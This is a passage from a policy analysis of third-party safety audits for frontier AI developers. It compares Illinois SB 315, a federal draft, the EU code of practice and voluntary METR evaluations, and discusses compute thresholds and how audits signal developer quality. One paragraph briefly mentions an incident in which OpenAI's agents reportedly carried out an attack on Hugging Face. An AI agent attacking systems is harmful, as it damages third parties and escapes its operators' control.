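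"Good enough" has a definition. The safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. In the simplest reading, a model passes if

expected benefits > probability of a catastrophe × harm it would cause

Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the probability of a catastrophe is below 2 percent. An auditor would approve the safeguards at 1 percent but not at 3 percent, and would struggle to tell the two apart for an event that has never happened. Many people would also object to a 1 percent chance of such a disaster, whatever the benefits.

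The draft has stronger audit rules than Illinois does. Auditors could demand access to staff and systems as well as documents, and they would have to report any material limits on what they saw. They would send their reports straight to CAISI, the federal testing body. If new information invalidated an earlier conclusion, they would have seven days to tell CAISI. This would partly solve the problem that conclusions about AI systems go out of date quickly.

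CAISI would also license the auditors. Each applicant would submit its methods and demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, and CAISI would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The developer would still choose among the licensed auditors. CAISI could order an extra audit to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, much as college staff repeated auditors' measurements in Gujarat. However, the draft doesn't require a different auditor to do it, and an auditor repeating its own audit has little reason to find a mistake.

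Under the draft, a developer that refused an audit could be fined up to $1 million a day, compared with a single fine of up to $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. But the public would learn less, because the draft doesn't require anyone to publish the audit reports and exempts them from freedom of information requests. CAISI and any state attorney general who opted in would get the full report, while the public might get nothing. In Illinois, the public gets a report that the company has redacted.

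The draft would also protect auditors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had audited. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, and an auditor that followed the rules couldn't be guilty of it. Melumad and Thoman's model suggests that auditors who don't have to pay damages for their mistakes have less reason to look hard for problems. Without some protection, though, a single catastrophe could bankrupt any audit firm, and few firms might accept the work. Auditors could still lose their licences, which is a weaker threat than damages but doesn't require a court case.

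Congress would first have to settle an argument about state laws. The draft would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, but not laws about how people deploy or use them. The Illinois audit covers both development and deployment, so courts might have to decide which parts Illinois could still enforce. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

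The audit requirement would expire after three years, which leaves time for about five rounds of audits. Illinois has prepared for a federal law of this kind by allowing developers to follow federal rules instead of the state's if the federal rules require audits and incident reports that are at least as strict. The White House accord would probably not qualify, because it is voluntary and has no reporting rules that Illinois could enforce.

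### External evaluation in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce their risks, but the act doesn't require an outsider to do the evaluation. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models. They can skip this if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

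The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a reluctant developer a reason not to look very hard for one. The code also focuses more on testing models than on examining companies. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta publicly declined to in 2025, although the act's duties apply even to developers that don't sign. Signing may therefore be a signal, but a weak one, since a company might refuse because of other parts of the code.

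### Models below the threshold

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. McCandlish said some of these models advanced the frontier of what AI can do, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. If the Illinois mandate were already in force, it would miss many of the most important models.

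A company with the required revenue needs an audit if it has even one model above the threshold. But the audit need not cover all of the company's models, because the framework is only required to apply to its frontier models, meaning those above the threshold. The same limit applies to the company's reports on new models and safety incidents.

| Developer | Models | Revenue | Needs an audit? | Models the framework must cover |
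|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | One at 3 × 10^26, four at 5 × 10^25 | $5 billion | Yes | The largest one |
| B | Five at 9 × 10^25 | $5 billion | No | None |
| C | One at 2 × 10^26 | $300 million | No | None |

Anthropic is probably like Developer A, since its revenue is far above $500 million and "most" implies that at least one Claude model was above the threshold. It would need an audit, but the auditor could ignore most of its 2026 models. If all its models fell below the threshold by 2028, it might not need an audit. The Illinois law covers a company that "trains" a frontier model, so a company could argue that a model trained years earlier doesn't count. The federal draft avoids this by covering any company that "has trained" one.

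Illinois counts later training as well as the first training run. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and another 4 × 10^25 to train it further, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the model. Some Claude models might exceed the threshold if Anthropic's figures leave out part of this later training.

Developers usually keep their computing totals secret, so outsiders can't check which developers the laws cover. The same weakness let New York employers decide whether the bias audit law applied to them. Illinois will reduce the problem slightly from January 2027, when every large frontier developer must file a yearly disclosure statement and the state will publish the names of those that have. A missing name could still mean either that a company is below the threshold or that it is breaking the law.

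McCandlish said that the Hugging Face incident had already fallen outside the rules because they rely on a training-compute threshold of 10^26. It is unclear how he knew this, since OpenAI's agents carried out the attack and he also said that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data. His main argument doesn't depend on this example. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold to 10^25. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for requesting a rule likely to burden it more than its competitors, though he can't be sure about that comparison either.

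A lower threshold would help only for a while. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warned that computing power is an imperfect guide to risk, and that better algorithms steadily reduce the amount needed for a given level of ability. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold keeps up for

log 10 / log g years

If *g* is 3, that is about 2.1 years. A threshold of 10^25 adopted in 2026 would then cover about as much in early 2029 as a threshold of 10^26 did in 2026.

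Lowering the threshold also brings in more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Auditors would have less work than those figures suggest, because the $500 million revenue test would keep the number of companies small and one audit can cover several models. The forecast also predates Anthropic's disclosure, which suggests that leading developers may be using less computing power than outsiders assumed.

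OpenAI proposed setting limits using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a basic model predicts text, where lower is better. Kaplan argues for measuring what models can do instead, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. In his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 compared with 0.902) but also scored lower on an index of abilities (137 compared with 149), so a limit based on loss would have restricted the weaker model first. He recommends combining tests of ability with other safeguards, including auditors placed inside companies.

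A model's ability is harder to use as a legal trigger because someone has to test it, and a developer that ran its own tests could run them badly to avoid an audit. It would be simpler to require every developer above the revenue threshold to have its most capable models audited, however much computing power they used. That would cover Developer B and extend Developer A's audit to models it now leaves out. It would still miss Developer C, whose model might be just as dangerous.

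### The objection from industry, and the developers who said yes

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, objected to SB 315 because private auditors would make subjective judgments. This is a better argument against the federal draft than against SB 315. An auditor in Illinois mostly checks whether a company did what it promised. Two competent auditors should usually agree on that if the promise is clear, though they may disagree about whether a deviation was material or whether the company kept a vague promise. The federal draft would require the auditor to weigh benefits against catastrophes, and reasonable people could disagree widely about that.

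Financial auditors make judgments too, such as whether a customer is likely to pay a bill, but common standards and review of their work keep those judgments in check. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues found none detailed enough for frontier AI. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, has argued that there is no agreed method, no qualified profession and no rule about what evidence is sufficient.

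The delay until 2028 leaves time to develop some of these, and a legal requirement gives audit firms a reason to invest in them. Without a mandate, the profession could take much longer to mature, because few people will train for work that nobody has to buy. But a mandate can attract small audit firms with less experienced staff, as happened in Europe, and Illinois has no licensing system to keep such firms out. California's register and standards could help fill that gap, but Illinois developers don't have to use them.

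Having government employees do the audits would also avoid relying on private judgment. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) argues, however, that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator and can use the same kind of technology as the companies they examine. Speed matters because models change every few months, but it doesn't make an auditor independent. The argument therefore supports using private auditors under supervision, not letting developers choose them freely.

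Scott Wisor, policy director at the Secure AI Project, says AI companies currently grade "their own homework", according to Anintent. Under SB 315, third parties will audit the companies, but the companies will still set most of the criteria.

Frontier developers supported SB 315, which may suggest that the law requires too little of them. The low fines and the fact that developers write their own frameworks give that view some support. Companies with less than $500 million in revenue don't need an audit, so the large developers' support probably wasn't an attempt to impose rules that small rivals can't afford.

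A more favourable explanation is that careful developers want to stop careless ones from saving money on safety, which would also benefit the public. A company that already works with outside evaluators would pay little extra under SB 315, while a rival that had refused them would have to pay the full cost. But supporting a bill takes little effort, and a careless developer could support a weak audit requirement as readily as a careful one could. Support for a stricter law would be stronger evidence that a developer is careful. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal rules that would require independent safety audits and pauses of 60 to 90 days between generations of models, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026).

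### What a developer can still signal

The table compares the main arrangements. METR's work at Anthropic represents voluntary audits, although other evaluators have weaker terms.

| | Coverage | Standard | Who picks and pays | Access | Publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary (METR at Anthropic) | What the two agree | METR's own judgment | Anthropic invites METR, which takes no fee | Similar to an employee's, with exceptions | METR publishes; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Bad publicity |
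| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Mostly the developer's own framework | Developer | Necessary materials | Redacted report and summary | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same revenue test | No audit required | – | – | Extent of outside evaluation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, but not for lacking an audit |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Developers that volunteer | State rules for auditors | Developer | By agreement | By agreement | None for going without |
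| Federal draft | Same thresholds as Illinois | The framework, and whether safeguards are adequate | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Documents, staff and systems | None required; full report goes to CAISI and to state attorneys general who opt in | Up to $1 million a day |
| EU code of practice | Signatories' models with systemic risk | Tests of those risks | Developer | Enough to run the tests | Mainly to the EU's AI Office | None for not signing; fines for breaching the AI Act |

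Once the Illinois mandate takes effect, outsiders will no longer learn anything about a large developer from the fact that it has an audit. A developer that commissions and publishes a full audit in 2027 will therefore send a signal that the same audit couldn't send a year later.

The mandate could also make the promises in a developer's framework a stronger signal, because the developer chooses what to promise and an auditor will check whether it complied. Suppose a strict promise brings a developer $2 million in extra trust, and an exposed breach costs it $10 million in lost trust and fines. Suppose also that a careful developer breaks the promise 5 percent of the time and a careless one 50 percent.

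| Expected loss from breaches | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Without an audit, when outsiders discover 10% of breaches | $0.05 million | $0.5 million |
| With an audit that exposes 80% of breaches | $0.4 million | $4 million |

An audit makes the promise informative because only the careful developer then gains by making it, whereas both developers would gain without an audit. Most of the deterrent comes from lost trust. If the $1 million fine were the only penalty for a breach, the careless developer would expect to lose $0.4 million and would promise anyway. The signal therefore depends on developers publishing audit reports detailed enough to show which promises they broke, and on readers comparing the promises as well as the results.

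Developers can also choose a demanding auditor or give it access that the law doesn't require. In Illinois, this could mean letting the auditor interview any employee and test models that the company uses only internally. Giving extra access would be weaker evidence of the developer's quality if it cost little to add to a mandatory audit, unless it also made the auditor much more likely to find problems.

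Developers can also send signals outside the audit itself, such as by delaying their own work. InfoCity reports that Anthropic postponed training its next flagship model by six weeks to improve its safety systems, and now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to speed up further development. A delay like this is about as burdensome for a careful developer as for a careless one, so it distinguishes them only if the careful one values the extra safety more. Outsiders would also need to know that the delay had happened, which an evaluator with METR's access to Anthropic could confirm.

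The most direct option is to also audit models that the law leaves out. Anthropic, for example, could have its auditor examine every Claude model, including the many trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A rival could easily make the same announcement, but its published report would have to describe what the auditor had reviewed.
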